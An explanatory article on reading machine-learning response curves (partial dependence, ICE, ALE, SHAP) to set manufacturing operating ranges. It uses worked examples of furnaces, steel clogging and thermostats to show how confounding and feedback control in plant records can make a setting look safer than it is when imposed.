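# Choosing operating settings from a predictive model's response curves: observed association and the effect of imposing a setting

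## What is a learned response curve, and how is it used to choose settings?

A learned response curve is a plot of a predictive model's output against one of its inputs. In manufacturing, the output is usually the probability that a product will be faulty, and the input is a setting the plant can adjust, such as oven temperature or feed rate. Engineers use these curves to choose operating ranges, the intervals of a setting within which they expect the fault rate to stay acceptable. The models learn from historical records of normal production, in which nobody varied the settings to learn their effect. A range that looks safe in these records can still produce too many faults when the plant imposes it.

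### The records and the model

Rajasekaran, Turanoglu Bekar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning-Based Analysis of Critical Process Parameters Influencing Product Quality Defects*, give an example of the records used to train a predictive model. They worked with Volvo Trucks on a foundry line that casts powertrain parts for heavy vehicles, and studied two machines that make the sand cores used to shape the inside of each casting. The records covered 571,673 products from January 2020 to May 2023. The team joined four sources: each component's production history; controller logs of the target value, actual value and tolerance for each process step; maintenance records; and reports of faulty castings. To label cores as good or bad, they traced each faulty casting back through several levels of components to the cores inside it. They then trained two classifiers, a random forest and a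 gradient-boosting model, both of which combine many decision trees.

A dataset like this is a table with one row per batch. Each row contains the settings, the measured conditions and a label, good or faulty. The trained classifier is a function f(x, c) that estimates the probability of a fault, where x is the setting under study and c is all the other inputs in the row.

In the foundry's logs, a target value is a setting fixed by a person or control program, while an actual value is a measurement that depends on the target and on the state of the machine and the material. The two are easy to confuse once both are columns in a table. A classifier can use either, and the measured values often predict better. Rottenwalter, Tilly and Owolabi (2025), in *Improving Industrial Injection Molding Processes with Explainable AI for Quality Classification*, recorded 1,171 cycles of a machine that moulds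 small plastic boxes, deliberately varying holding pressure, holding time, injection volume and other parameters. They trained a neural network on 19 inputs and ranked the inputs 30 times, using three explanation methods on ten training runs each. Actual clamping force was among the top inputs in 21 of the 30 rankings, and screw torque in 15. Both help to predict quality, but an operator cannot set screw torque directly, so a response curve drawn against it does not directly show which settings to choose.

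### Four kinds of response curve

The most common response curve is the partial dependence plot, which Friedman (2001), in *Greedy function approximation*, introduced along with a method for boosting decision trees. For n batches the formula is

PD(x) = (1/n) × [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, cₙ)]

To compute one point on the curve, an analyst replaces the recorded setting in every row of the table with one chosen value, leaves the other columns unchanged, runs the model on all the rows, and averages the predictions. Repeating this over a grid of values traces the curve. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) explains the result as the average prediction "If feature X was set to a specific value for everyone". Here, "set" means changing values in a copy of the table, not adjusting a machine.

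An invented example with four batches shows the arithmetic. The setting is the barrel temperature of a moulding machine, and the only other input is resin moisture. The last four columns give the model's predicted fault probability for each batch when its temperature is replaced with a chosen value.

| Batch | Recorded temperature | Moisture | At 220 °C | At 230 °C | At 240 °C | At 250 °C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
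| A | 220 °C | 0.02% | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| B | 220 °C | 0.04% | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.11 |
| C | 230 °C | 0.06% | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| D | 240 °C | 0.10% | 0.24 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.11 |

The partial dependence at 230 °C is (0.01 + 0.02 + 0.05 + 0.12) / 4 = 0.05. The same calculation gives 0.10 at 220 °C, 0.06 at 240 °C and 0.11 at 250 °C, so the curve dips in the middle.

Each row of predictions, plotted by itself, is an individual conditional expectation (ICE) curve. In *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed plotting all of these curves because partial dependence shows only their average, which can hide large differences between them. They simulated 1,000 observations in which the outcome rose steeply with one input when a second input was positive, and fell just as steeply when the second was negative. The partial dependence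 plot was nearly flat, but the ICE plot showed two groups of lines with opposite slopes. *Global Sensitivity Analysis for Engineering Design Based on Individual Conditional Expectations* (2025) gives the same warning to design engineers, who might otherwise take a flat partial dependence curve to mean that a variable has no effect.

Accumulated local effects (ALE) come from Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*. Partial dependence asks the model about every combination of a temperature and a batch, including combinations far from anything in the records. ALE keeps the questions local. The procedure divides the range of the setting into short intervals with edges z₀, z₁, z₂ and so on. Within each interval it takes only the batches that really ran there, computes the change in prediction from the lower edge to the upper one,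 and averages:

step k = average of [f(zₖ, cᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, cᵢ)] over the batches i in interval k

The curve is the running sum of the steps from left to right, minus a constant that makes the curve's average over the data zero.

In the four-batch table, only batch D is in the interval from 230 to 240 °C, counting a batch at the upper edge as inside. Its prediction falls from 0.12 to 0.08 over that step, so the ALE curve drops by 0.04. Partial dependence rises by 0.01 over the same step because it also includes three drier batches, for which the model predicts more faults at the higher temperature. The two curves therefore slope in opposite directions, although they come from the same model and batches, and an engineer deciding whether to raise the temperature would reach a different conclusion from each plot.

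The SHAP dependence plot starts from a method for explaining single predictions. SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, divides the gap between one batch's prediction and the average prediction among the inputs, using a rule from game theory. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the share of input j as

φⱼ = sum over S of w(S) × [v(S with j added) − v(S)], where w(S) = |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M!

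Here M is the number of inputs, S runs over every subset of the inputs that leaves out j, |S| is the number of inputs in S, and v(S) is the expected prediction when only the inputs in S are known. The weights average over all the orders in which the inputs could become known. A dependence plot has one dot per batch, with the recorded value of the setting on the horizontal axis and its SHAP value on the vertical axis. Vertical scatter among dots with the same setting can show that the setting's contribution to the prediction depends on other inputs. In a survival model that Lundberg and colleagues fitted to health records of 9,932 people, colouring the dots by age showed that high blood pressure raised predicted risk more in the young than in the old.

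### From a curve to an operating range

To get an operating range from the curve, the engineer chooses the largest acceptable fault probability, α, draws a horizontal line at that value, and keeps the settings where the curve is on or below the line. The operating range is the set of all x with PD(x) ≤ α.

With straight lines between the computed points, the curve averaged over the four batches falls below the limit of 0.07 at 226 °C and rises above it again at 242 °C, so the proposed range is 226 to 242 °C. This range is for the average batch, and an engineer who sees only the averaged curve can't tell whether it suits every batch. The ICE curve for batch D, the dampest, never falls below 0.08, so the model predicts that no temperature on the grid meets the limit for resin that wet.

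ALE and SHAP plots show departures from an average, so the engineer has to add that average back before applying a limit such as 0.07. SHAP values for boosted trees are often in log odds, in which case the engineer also has to convert the result to a probability.

Hong, Hong and colleagues (2025) carried out the whole procedure on real records in *Enhancing the Product Quality of the Injection Process Using eXplainable Artificial Intelligence*. Their data described 7,990 car windshield side mouldings made over about five weeks in 2020. From the 45 recorded variables, they kept 16 that they judged controllable, mainly screw speeds, pressures and temperatures. They trained two boosted-tree classifiers, XGBoost and LightGBM, on half the records and set the other half aside. They used SHAP values to select the inputs that together accounted for 70% of total importance, then used ICE curves, with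 thresholds of 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2, to find a control range for each of these inputs.

Hong and colleagues' main result is a fall in the defect rate from 1.00% to 0.21% with the XGBoost ranges and to 0.13% with the LightGBM ranges. They calculated the lower rates by counting defects among the held-out records inside the proposed ranges. They were therefore comparing products the plant had already made, and did not run the machine inside the new ranges. The held-out half had only 40 defects, so the lower rates are based on only a few faulty parts, and some of the LightGBM ranges contained no records.

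Other details also affect how reliable the ranges are. Both classifiers were right on 99.02% of the held-out products, but calling every product normal would have been right on 99.00%, and each classifier caught 15 of the 40 defects. Several of the controllable inputs also appear to be sensor readings. They include the average screw speed and maximum injection pressure of each cycle, and sample rows show one barrel temperature at 276.5, 276.2 and 276.8 °C, as if it were varying around a setpoint. A range for a reading must be converted into a range for the setpoint before anyone can use it.

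The third detail is the height of the horizontal line. Only 31 of the 3,995 training products were defective, so Hong and colleagues used a common remedy for rare faults. They added synthetic defects, made by interpolating between real ones, until the two classes were equal in number. Rajasekaran and colleagues instead balanced their foundry data by discarding good cores. Either way, half the products in the training data are faulty, so the model's predicted fault probabilities are far too high for the real plant. If such a model were otherwise accurate, a predicted fault probability of 0.05 would correspond to odds of (0.05/0.95) × (31/3,964) in the original data, or about one fault in 2,400 products. A limit read directly from the plot would therefore be much stricter than it looks. Engineers can correct for this if they know the data were rebalanced.

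### Other published uses

Ranges can also be obtained from a model without drawing a curve. In *A scalable random forest (SRF) approach for non-linear predictive modelling*, Al-Ebrahim and Ransing (2026) derived them from the splits in a random forest. In each tree, they selected the quarter of leaves with the lowest predicted defect scores, traced the splits back to the root, and recorded the interval that each path allowed for each input. They averaged the end points of those intervals to get an "optimal" range and used the remaining paths to get a range to avoid. They cross-checked the results against partial dependence and ICE curves.

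Their industrial case was a foundry that casts a nickel-based superalloy, with 60 records, 16 composition variables and a score for shrinkage defects as the outcome. They proposed narrow ranges of 0.096% to 0.111% for carbon, 7.780% to 7.979% for cobalt and 3.129% to 3.262% for aluminium, and proposed keeping titanium out of the band from 3.113% to 3.230%. The optimal range for the sum of aluminium and titanium was 6.277% to 6.477%. With aluminium in the middle of its range, the limit on the sum leaves titanium between about 3.08% and 3.28%, and more than half of that interval is the band to avoid. A metallurgist could satisfy all three limits, but the separate ranges do not make it obvious how little room is left for titanium.

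Sixty records is also very little data. An appendix to the same paper suggests at least 350 samples for reasonable accuracy, and the foundry case reached 360 records by adding synthetic data. Al-Ebrahim and Ransing call the ranges "hypothesis-generating" and describe them as candidates for trial in production, but they report no such trial.

A third approach starts from an individual failure. A counterfactual explanation is a small change to a model's inputs that would have changed its prediction, in this case from faulty to good. *MOXAI* (Heistracher, Wachsenegger and colleagues, 2024) used such explanations to recommend machine parameters. Its data were 10,000 simulated samples of a milling process, from a public dataset with explicit rules for when most types of failure occur. For each failed sample in the test set, the method searched for nearby values that the model would classify as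 healthy. The rules were then used to check whether the change would actually have prevented the failure.

With a decision tree or a random forest as the classifier, 98% of the suggestions worked, compared with 81% for a nearest-neighbour model and 68% for a neural network. All of these models had scored well as predictors. On F1, a measure that combines missed failures and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, the nearest-neighbour model scored 0.97 and the neural network 0.96. A model that predicted ordinary samples well could therefore still give poor suggestions for changing them, even in a simulation with fixed rules. The search could also alter any input, including air temperature and tool wear. Heistracher and colleagues note that a real plant would probably have to restrict it to parameters that can be changed at the machine. They did not test any of the suggestions on a physical machine.

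### Three quantities that look alike

All of these methods produce a statement of the form "at setting x, the fault probability is about so much", which could refer to at least three different quantities. Zhao and Hastie (2019) write them side by side in *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models*. They are as follows, where y is the event that a batch is faulty:

| Symbol | In words |
|---|---|
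| p(y \| x) | The fault rate among batches that happened to run at x |
| PD(x) | The model's average prediction when x replaces the recorded setting in every row |
| p(y \| do(x)) | The fault rate if the plant fixed the setting at x for every batch |

The "do" in the last row is the computer scientist Judea Pearl's notation for imposing a setting, which means fixing it regardless of what would otherwise have determined it. The interventional effect of a setting is how the outcome changes as the imposed value changes. Zhao and Hastie give the example of students whose hours of study determine their grades. A teacher can estimate from a high grade that a student studied for many hours, but adding a few points to the grade will not change the hours. In symbols, p(hours | do(grade)) is the same for every grade, even though p(hours | grade) varies with the grade.

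The four-batch table gives the first two quantities at 220 °C if the model's predictions are used in place of observed fault rates. Batches A and B ran at that temperature, and their average prediction is 0.03. The partial dependence is 0.10, so a limit of 0.07 would allow 220 °C by the first figure but not by the second. A plant about to change a setpoint needs the third quantity, which can't be calculated from the table alone. It equals the partial dependence only when certain conditions hold for how the records were generated.

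Stating those conditions requires three more terms. A confounder is a factor, recorded or not, that influences both the chosen setting and the outcome. Resin moisture would be one if operators ran damp resin hotter and damp resin also caused faults. A mediator is a variable through which a setting affects the outcome. For example, the barrel setpoint acts through the actual temperature of the melt. Support is the region of combined settings and conditions in which the records contain enough batches to learn from. The table has no batch as damp as D that ran at 220 °C, so that combination is outside the support, but the model still predicted 0.24 for it.

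## Why can a range that looked safe in the records fail when it is imposed?

A range that looked safe can fail because its recorded fault rate depends partly on which batches ran in it. Operators, recipes and automatic controllers determine settings based on conditions such as feed quality, and those conditions often affect the fault rate too. When a plant imposes one setting on every batch, the setting no longer depends on those conditions, so the recorded fault rate may no longer apply.

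### A furnace with clean and dirty feed

Consider an invented furnace that runs each batch at either a low or a high temperature. Half the batches have clean feed and half have dirty feed. The operators can see which is which, but nobody records it. The true fault rates are:

| Feed | Low temperature | High temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 5% | 10% |
| Dirty | 20% | 40% |

The high temperature doubles the fault rate for both kinds of feed. It also finishes batches sooner, so the operators use it where it does the least harm, on 90% of the clean batches and 10% of the dirty ones. Over 2,000 batches the counts come out as follows:

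| Feed | Batches at low | Faults at low | Batches at high | Faults at high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 100 | 5 | 900 | 90 |
| Dirty | 900 | 180 | 100 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 185 | 1,000 | 130 |

The database contains only the bottom row. It shows faults in 18.5% of batches at the low temperature and 13% at the high one, so a response curve fitted to these records slopes downwards. If the plant allows faults in at most 15% of batches, an engineer reading the curve would approve the high temperature and reject the low one.

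Suppose the plant then runs the next 2,000 batches at the high temperature, whatever the feed. The 1,000 clean batches produce 100 faults and the 1,000 dirty batches produce 400, for an overall fault rate of 25%. At the low temperature, the same batches would have produced 50 and 200 faults, a rate of 12.5%. The engineer has therefore approved a setting that exceeds the limit, when the rejected setting would have met it. The change was meant to lower the overall fault rate from 15.75%, the rate under the operators' own choices, to 13%, but it raised the rate to 25%.

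Imposing the high temperature changes the mix of feed run at that temperature, but not how the furnace responds to heat. In the records, 90% of the hot batches were clean, so the overall rate was 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 40% = 13%. When every batch runs hot, only half are clean, and the rate rises to 0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 40% = 25%. The high temperature is worse for both clean and dirty feed, yet looks better when the two are pooled in the records, a reversal that statisticians call Simpson's paradox.

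If the plant had recorded feed quality, an engineer could have compared fault rates at different temperatures within each grade and then averaged over the grades, which is back-door adjustment. Without that information, more data would not help, because two million batches would give the same 13% and 18.5% with smaller error bars. A furnace in which feed quality made no difference and heat cut faults from 18.5% to 13% would produce identical records, so no analysis of temperature and faults alone can distinguish the two furnaces.

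How misleading the records are depends on how closely the operators match the temperature to the feed. Suppose they run a share q of the clean batches hot and a share 1 − q of the dirty ones. The recorded fault rate is then 40% − 30% × q at the high temperature and 5% + 15% × q at the low one.

| q | Recorded at high | Recorded at low | Setting that appears to meet the 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
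| 50% | 25% | 12.5% | Low |
| 70% | 19% | 15.5% | Neither |
| 80% | 16% | 17% | Neither |
| 90% | 13% | 18.5% | High |
| 100% | 10% | 20% | High |

At 50%, the choice of temperature does not depend on the feed, and the records show the true effect of heat. The apparent effect changes sign at about 78%. So the better the operators are at keeping dirty feed away from the high temperature, the safer that temperature looks in the records, and the less useful the records are for predicting what happens when it is imposed.

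### Why hold-out accuracy gives no warning

Engineers usually test a model on records kept out of its training. In the furnace example, a random sample of 400 held-out batches would contain, on average, 200 hot batches with 26 faults and 200 cool batches with 37. A model trained on the remaining records predicts fault rates of 13% and 18.5%, which match these counts because the same operators chose the temperatures of the test batches by the same rule. Testing on next month's production would give the same result as long as the operators kept following that rule.

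A model that correctly predicted the effect of imposing a temperature would score worse on this test. It would predict fault rates of 25% at the high temperature and 12.5% at the low one, or 50 and 25 faults in the held-out sample. Its mean squared error would be 0.141, against 0.132 for the model that misleads the engineer. A team that picked the model with the lower error would therefore pick the wrong one for choosing a temperature.

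Counting faults among held-out records inside a proposed range, as Hong and colleagues did for car mouldings, has the same weakness. For the furnace, that count would show the fault rate falling from 15.75% to 13% at the high temperature, which is correct only for the batches that operators chose to run hot.

A good hold-out score shows only how well the model predicts faults while the plant runs as before. That is enough for some purposes, such as raising an alarm when a batch looks risky, where it doesn't matter whether temperature causes the faults or is merely associated with clean feed. *Observational process data analytics using causal inference* (Yang and Bequette, 2022) distinguishes passive uses of plant data, such as monitoring, from active ones, such as control and optimisation. Only the active uses require knowledge of cause and effect.

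The statistician George Box (1996) similarly warned in *Quality Quandaries* that a regression fitted to happenstance data, his name for records of normal operation, may be useful for prediction but still be "totally misleading" about causes.

### Operators who respond to trouble

Box had raised the problem thirty years earlier, in *Use and Abuse of Regression* (1966), with an example from a chemical plant. An unnoticed impurity gets into some batches, where it lowers the yield and makes the contents of the vessel froth. Higher pressure stops the frothing, so the operators raise the pressure whenever they see froth. Pressure itself has no effect on yield. The plant's records will nevertheless show low yields at high pressure, and an analyst who fits a regression to them may recommend lowering the pressure.

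Suppose half the batches contain the impurity, yield is 70% with it and 80% without it at either pressure, and operators use high pressure on 90% of the impure batches and 10% of the pure ones. The average recorded yield is then 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 80% = 71% at high pressure and 79% at low pressure. If a manager ordered low pressure for every batch, hoping for 79%, the frothing would come back and the average yield would be 75%, the same as before.

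In Box's plant, a harmless remedy looks harmful because operators apply it to bad batches. This is the opposite of the error in the furnace example, where a harmful setting looked safe because operators avoided it when the feed was bad. An engineer therefore can't correct for operators' choices by assuming that the records always make a setting look better than it is, or always worse, because the direction of the error depends on what the operators were reacting to and why.

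Box advised that finding out what happens to a system when you interfere with it requires interfering with it. Rotari and Kulahci write in *Correlation to causality* that randomised experiments remain the conventional way to establish causes in manufacturing, but that cheap sensors and computing have increased the temptation to use observational data instead.

### Recipes: clogging in a steel plant

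In both examples so far, a person reacts to the current batch. A written recipe can create the same problem, and Yang and Bequette encountered this at a plant owned by the steelmaker Cleveland-Cliffs. They studied clogging, a fault in which solids build up in the channel that liquid steel flows through and restrict the flow. Their two years of production data covered 37 inputs, including the steel's composition, temperature measurements and details of its treatment in the ladle. Operators had labelled each sample as faulty or normal.

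The team trained boosted decision trees and neural networks to predict clogging from these inputs. They planned to search for better recipes using the trained model in place of the plant. The model predicted well. *Data-driven modeling for smart manufacturing systems*, a thesis from the same project, describes a model that predicts a fault ten minutes ahead. But when the team used their model to look for improvements, the resulting strategy contradicted what metallurgists knew about the process.

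Yang and Bequette examined the contradiction using one input, scrap, which is recycled steel that the plant uses as both raw material and coolant. In the records, batches with more scrap clogged less often, so adding scrap seemed to reduce clogging. Metallurgists expected it to increase clogging, because scrap makes steel dirtier and dirtier steel is more likely to clog.

They then fitted two logistic regressions, models in which each one-unit increase in an input changes the log odds of a fault by a fixed amount. The first used only scrap as an input, and the second used scrap and aluminium.

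| Inputs in the regression | Scrap coefficient | p-value | Aluminium coefficient | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrap | −0.035 | 0.0474 | | |
| Scrap and aluminium | +0.075 | 0.0376 | +0.233 | 0.09 |

Each extra unit of scrap is associated with about 3% lower odds of clogging when scrap is considered alone, but about 8% higher odds when batches with equal amounts of aluminium are compared.

Yang and Bequette explain this by a variable missing from the dataset, the temperature that each recipe sets for the liquid steel. The plant adds scrap to cool the steel and aluminium to heat it, since aluminium gives off heat as it oxidises. A batch that needs cooling therefore gets a lot of scrap and little aluminium, and a batch that needs heating gets the reverse. Aluminium oxide is one of the main components of the clogs. Batches with a lot of scrap clogged less because they contained less aluminium,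 but in the first regression the scrap itself appeared to reduce clogging.

A short calculation shows how strong this pattern would have to be. In an ordinary linear regression, the coefficient for scrap alone equals its coefficient with aluminium included, plus aluminium's coefficient multiplied by d, the average change in aluminium per extra unit of scrap:

−0.035 = 0.075 + 0.233 × d

This gives d = −0.47, so aluminium would have to fall by about half a unit for each extra unit of scrap. The relation is only approximate for logistic regression, but it shows that the sign can flip without an extreme trade-off between the two materials.

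The statistical evidence for the corrected coefficient is modest. The p-values imply a 95% confidence interval for scrap from about −0.070 to just below zero in the first regression, and from 0.004 to 0.146 in the second. Aluminium, on which the whole explanation depends, is not significant at the usual 0.05 level. These figures also assume that the batches are independent. Box warned that dependence between the errors can affect this kind of analysis "disastrously", and successive batches at a steel plant may well share materials and equipment conditions. If they do, the true uncertainty is probably larger.

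The correction also assumes that the setpoint affects clogging only through scrap and aluminium. If the temperature of the steel itself affected clogging, comparing batches with equal aluminium would leave some of the bias in place. The recipes also adjusted many of the 35 other inputs together.

The scrap coefficient of +0.075 comes from comparing batches with aluminium held fixed. A plant that imposed more scrap would need extra heat to reach the same temperature, and if it got that heat from aluminium, clogging could rise by more than the coefficient suggests.

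Yang and Bequette considered the correction successful because it agreed with field knowledge. They do not report a trial in which the plant changed the amount of scrap and counted the clogs. They had also relied on field knowledge for the causal diagram that led them to include aluminium, so the agreement is weaker support than an independent test would be. The case does show that an accurate model can recommend a change that the plant's own experts have good reason to reject. The team caught the problem because metallurgists already knew which way scrap should affect clogging. If the setting had been less familiar, the team might have had no reason to look for a missing cause.

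The same paper includes a simulated reactor, for which the right answer is known. The reactor turns a raw material into a product, some of which then breaks down into a by-product. The concentration of the feed varies from batch to batch, and a simulated operator lowers the feed rate when the feed is more concentrated, to keep the product steady. The operator's choices also vary at random. Yang and Bequette generated 2,000 samples and asked whether investing in more uniform raw material or in a flow controller to replace the operator would do more to reduce variation in the product.

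| Measure | Feed rate | Feed concentration |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance from standard sensitivity analysis | 0.113 | 0.876 |
| Reduction in variance estimated by causal analysis | 0.034 | 0.024 |
| Variance left when the simulation holds this input constant | 0.0254 | 0.0354 |

The standard sensitivity analysis, run on a model fitted to the operator's data, strongly favours feed concentration. The causal analysis favours the feed rate, and the simulation confirms this, since fixing the feed rate leaves less variance than fixing the concentration. Confounding may not be the only reason for the disagreement. The sensitivity analysis covered only the range within one standard deviation of the normal operating point, while the simulated investments removed all the variation in an input. Yang and Bequette also gave the causal method the correct diagram of the reactor, which engineers at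 a real plant would have to work out for themselves.

### Controllers that hide what a setting does

An automatic controller adjusts a setting more consistently than any operator, and so it can distort the records more. The statistician Cosma Shalizi works through a household version in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference* (2021). Let X be the temperature outside a house, C the amount of cooling, and Y the temperature indoors. Each morning the owner measures X and sets the cooling accordingly:

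C = a + bX + e₁

Y = X − C + e₂

Here e₁ is the owner's error in measuring the temperature and setting the dial, and e₂ covers all other indoor fluctuations. Both average zero and are independent of the weather. In the second equation, the true effect of one more unit of cooling is to make the house one degree colder.

The owner wants the house to average y₀ degrees in any weather. Substituting the first equation into the second gives an average indoor temperature of (1 − b)X − a. For this to equal y₀ at every value of X, b must be 1 and a must be −y₀. The indoor temperature then becomes

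Y = X − (X − y₀ + e₁) + e₂ = y₀ − e₁ + e₂

The outdoor temperature no longer appears in the equation. It directly affects the indoor temperature, but the two are uncorrelated in the records.

The cooling nearly disappears as well. A regression of Y on C alone has the slope

[b(1 − b)V − v] / [b²V + v]

where V is the variance of the outdoor temperature and v is the variance of the owner's error. Suppose that the outdoor temperature has a standard deviation of 10 degrees and the owner's error a standard deviation of 1 degree, so that V = 100 and v = 1. The true effect of a unit of cooling is always −1, but the slope in the records depends on how the owner responds to the weather:

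| Owner's response to one degree outdoors (b) | Slope of indoor temperature on cooling |
|---|---|
| 0 (ignores the weather) | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | +0.92 |
| 0.9 | +0.10 |
| 1 (full compensation) | −0.01 |

With full compensation, cooling appears to do almost nothing. With partial compensation, it appears to heat the house, because the owner uses the most cooling on the hottest days but not quite enough to offset the heat. The slope is right only in the first row, where the amount of cooling is unrelated to the weather. A randomised trial creates this condition on purpose.

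The last row is the most dangerous case for someone choosing an operating range. The house was close to its target at every recorded level of cooling, so every level looks safe, and an engineer might reasonably fix the cooling at the cheapest one. But the house stayed close to its target because the cooling varied with the weather. With the cooling fixed, the indoor temperature would follow the weather, and its standard deviation would rise from about 1.4 degrees to about 10, if the fluctuations in e₂ also have a standard deviation of 1 degree.

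Shalizi points out that a regression on both outdoor temperature and cooling recovers the true effects, +1 and −1, as long as control is imperfect. This works because the owner's errors cause changes in cooling that the weather doesn't explain. With a perfect controller, cooling would be an exact function of the outdoor temperature, and the regression could not separate their effects. The method also requires a record of the outdoor temperature. A plant may not have recorded the disturbance its controller is cancelling, such as a change in the raw material or a slow build-up of dirt in a heat exchanger.

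The owner in Shalizi's example reacts to the weather before it affects the house, which engineers call feedforward control. An ordinary thermostat uses feedback control, which measures the indoor temperature and corrects it after it drifts. Records from either kind of control can mislead in the same way, because keeping the indoor temperature constant as the weather changes requires the cooling to track the weather. Feedback adds another difficulty, because the setting and the outcome influence each other. Yang and Bequette caution that such loops violate their method's assumption that the causal diagram has no cycles.

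In a factory, the equivalent of the cooling is often a heater's power or a valve's opening. A controller may raise a furnace's heater power as the insulation wears, and hold the temperature so steady that power has no visible relation to faults. A model trained on records from this furnace may rank heater power among its least important inputs and give it a flat response curve, yet holding the power constant could spoil many batches.

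Tight control can also hide the effect of the controlled quantity. Box noted in 1966 that plants tend to keep their most influential variables within narrow limits because those variables matter. A regression on the records may then find no significant effect. The uncertainty in a regression slope is inversely proportional to the spread of the input and to the square root of the number of batches. If a plant holds a temperature to a tenth of the spread that an experiment would use, it would need records from about a hundred times as many batches as the experiment to measure the effect equally well, even without confounding.

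## When does a response curve equal the effect of imposing a setting?

A partial dependence curve equals the effect of imposing a setting if the model's other inputs account for every confounder and the setting affects none of those inputs. Zhao and Hastie reached this result by noticing that Friedman's formula for partial dependence has the same form as Pearl's formula for back-door adjustment. Friedman had proposed his formula as a way to visualize a model.

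### One formula with two origins

With x for the setting and c for all the other inputs, as before, the recorded fault rate at x is

p(y | x) = sum over c of p(y | x, c) × p(c | x)

The weights p(c | x) describe the mix of conditions among the batches that happened to run at x. The fault rate if the plant imposes x is a similar sum:

p(y | do(x)) = sum over c of p(y | do(x), c) × p(c | do(x))

Two assumptions make this sum computable from records. If the setting does not affect c, then imposing x leaves the mix of conditions as it was, so p(c | do(x)) = p(c). And if batches with the same c received different settings only for reasons unrelated to faults, then the ones that ran at x are a fair sample of all batches with that c, so p(y | do(x), c) = p(y | x, c). Substituting both gives the back-door adjustment:

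p(y | do(x)) = sum over c of p(y | x, c) × p(c)

A classifier f(x, c) estimates p(y | x, c). Averaging its predictions over all rows of the table weights each c by how often it occurs, which is p(c). Partial dependence is therefore the same sum, Σ_c p(y | x, c) p(c), with the model's estimate in place of the true probability p(y | x, c).

If the furnace operators had recorded feed quality, partial dependence would have weighted clean and dirty feed equally at both temperatures. The curve would then have shown the true values, 12.5% at the low temperature and 25% at the high one. Adding a column for feed quality corrects the curve without changing the learning algorithm.

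### The back-door criterion

To decide whether the inputs in c are sufficient, an engineer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. A path is any sequence of connected arrows, whichever way they point, and a back-door path is one that begins with an arrow into the setting. Pearl's back-door criterion requires that the setting does not affect any input in c, directly or indirectly, and that the inputs in c together block every back-door path from the setting to the outcome.

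Including the middle variable of a chain (A → B → C) or a fork (A ← B → C) blocks the path. A collider, a variable with two arrows pointing into it (A → B ← C), blocks the path when left out, but including it or one of its consequences opens the path.

One of Zhao and Hastie's diagrams shows how this can mislead an engineer who has already recorded a confounder. In plant terms, suppose feed grade affects both the furnace temperature that operators choose and the fault rate. The supplier affects the grade and also, through the recipe, the temperature. Storage humidity affects the grade and also causes faults directly. Including grade in the model blocks the path temperature ← grade → faults, but it opens temperature ← supplier → grade ← humidity → faults. Among batches of equal grade, those from the better supplier are more likely to have been stored damp, since otherwise their grade would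 have been higher. Temperature is then associated with humidity, and so with faults. Adding either supplier or humidity to the model blocks this second path as well.

We cannot confirm from the table of records that a diagram is right. Zhao and Hastie write that verifying the back-door condition takes considerable domain knowledge, and that people collecting data for a prediction task usually neglect it.

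### Conditions besides the choice of inputs

The derivation also assumes that f(x, c) is close to the true probability wherever the average uses it. This requires support, meaning that batches have run under those conditions, and a good fit to the data from them. Zhao and Hastie fitted three algorithms (a random forest, boosted trees and Bayesian regression trees) to data on 398 car models to study how acceleration time affects fuel economy. The two are strongly correlated, but all three partial dependence curves were much flatter than the scatter plot, and the algorithms disagreed about whether the remaining effect was positive or negative. The causal assumptions were the same for all three curves, so the disagreement came from the fitting. A model trained on rebalanced data also fails this condition until someone corrects its probabilities to reflect the plant's real fault rate.

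The last condition is that the plant can impose the setting as the records describe it. A temperature setpoint usually meets this condition, but a measured temperature of 230 °C may not, because operators could reach it by raising the setpoint, slowing the feed or repairing the insulation. Each action might produce a different fault rate, in which case do(230 °C) has no single meaning.

*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) treats partial dependence as an average causal effect if the model performs well and the remaining inputs are a valid adjustment set.

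### Which columns belong in the model

Data scientists commonly include any column that improves prediction. If the response curve is meant to have a causal meaning, whether to include a column depends on its position in the causal diagram.

| Kind of column | Example, for a furnace setpoint | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Cause of both the setting and faults | Feed quality that operators react to | Include |
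| Cause of faults only | Feed impurity that nobody reacts to | Optional, but makes the estimate more precise |
| Cause of the setting only | Shift schedule, if it affects only the chosen temperature | Leave out, since it makes the estimate less precise |
| Mediator | Measured temperature of the melt | Leave out |
| Consequence of both the setting and faults | Whether inspectors checked the batch twice | Leave out |
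| Duplicate of the setting | The same setpoint logged by a second system | Keep one copy |

Adjusting for something that both the setting and the fault influence can make the setting appear to affect faults when it does not. Suppose temperature has no influence on faults, and 100 of 1,000 hot batches and 100 of 1,000 cool ones are faulty. Inspectors recheck 90% of the faulty batches, 50% of the good hot batches, because heat discolours the surface, and 10% of the good cool ones. Among the rechecked batches, 90 of 540 hot ones (17%) are faulty, compared with 90 of 180 cool ones (50%).

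| | Hot | Cool |
|---|---|---|
| Rechecked | 90 faults in 540 batches (16.7%) | 90 faults in 180 batches (50%) |
| Not rechecked | 10 faults in 460 batches (2.2%) | 10 faults in 820 batches (1.2%) |

Inspectors rechecked 36% of all batches, so the partial dependence is 0.36 × 16.7% + 0.64 × 2.2% = 7.4% at the high temperature and 0.36 × 50% + 0.64 × 1.2% = 18.8% at the low one. The higher temperature appears to prevent more than half the faults. Without the recheck column, the model would give the correct answer, 10% at both temperatures. But the column improves prediction, so a team that chose inputs by accuracy would keep it.

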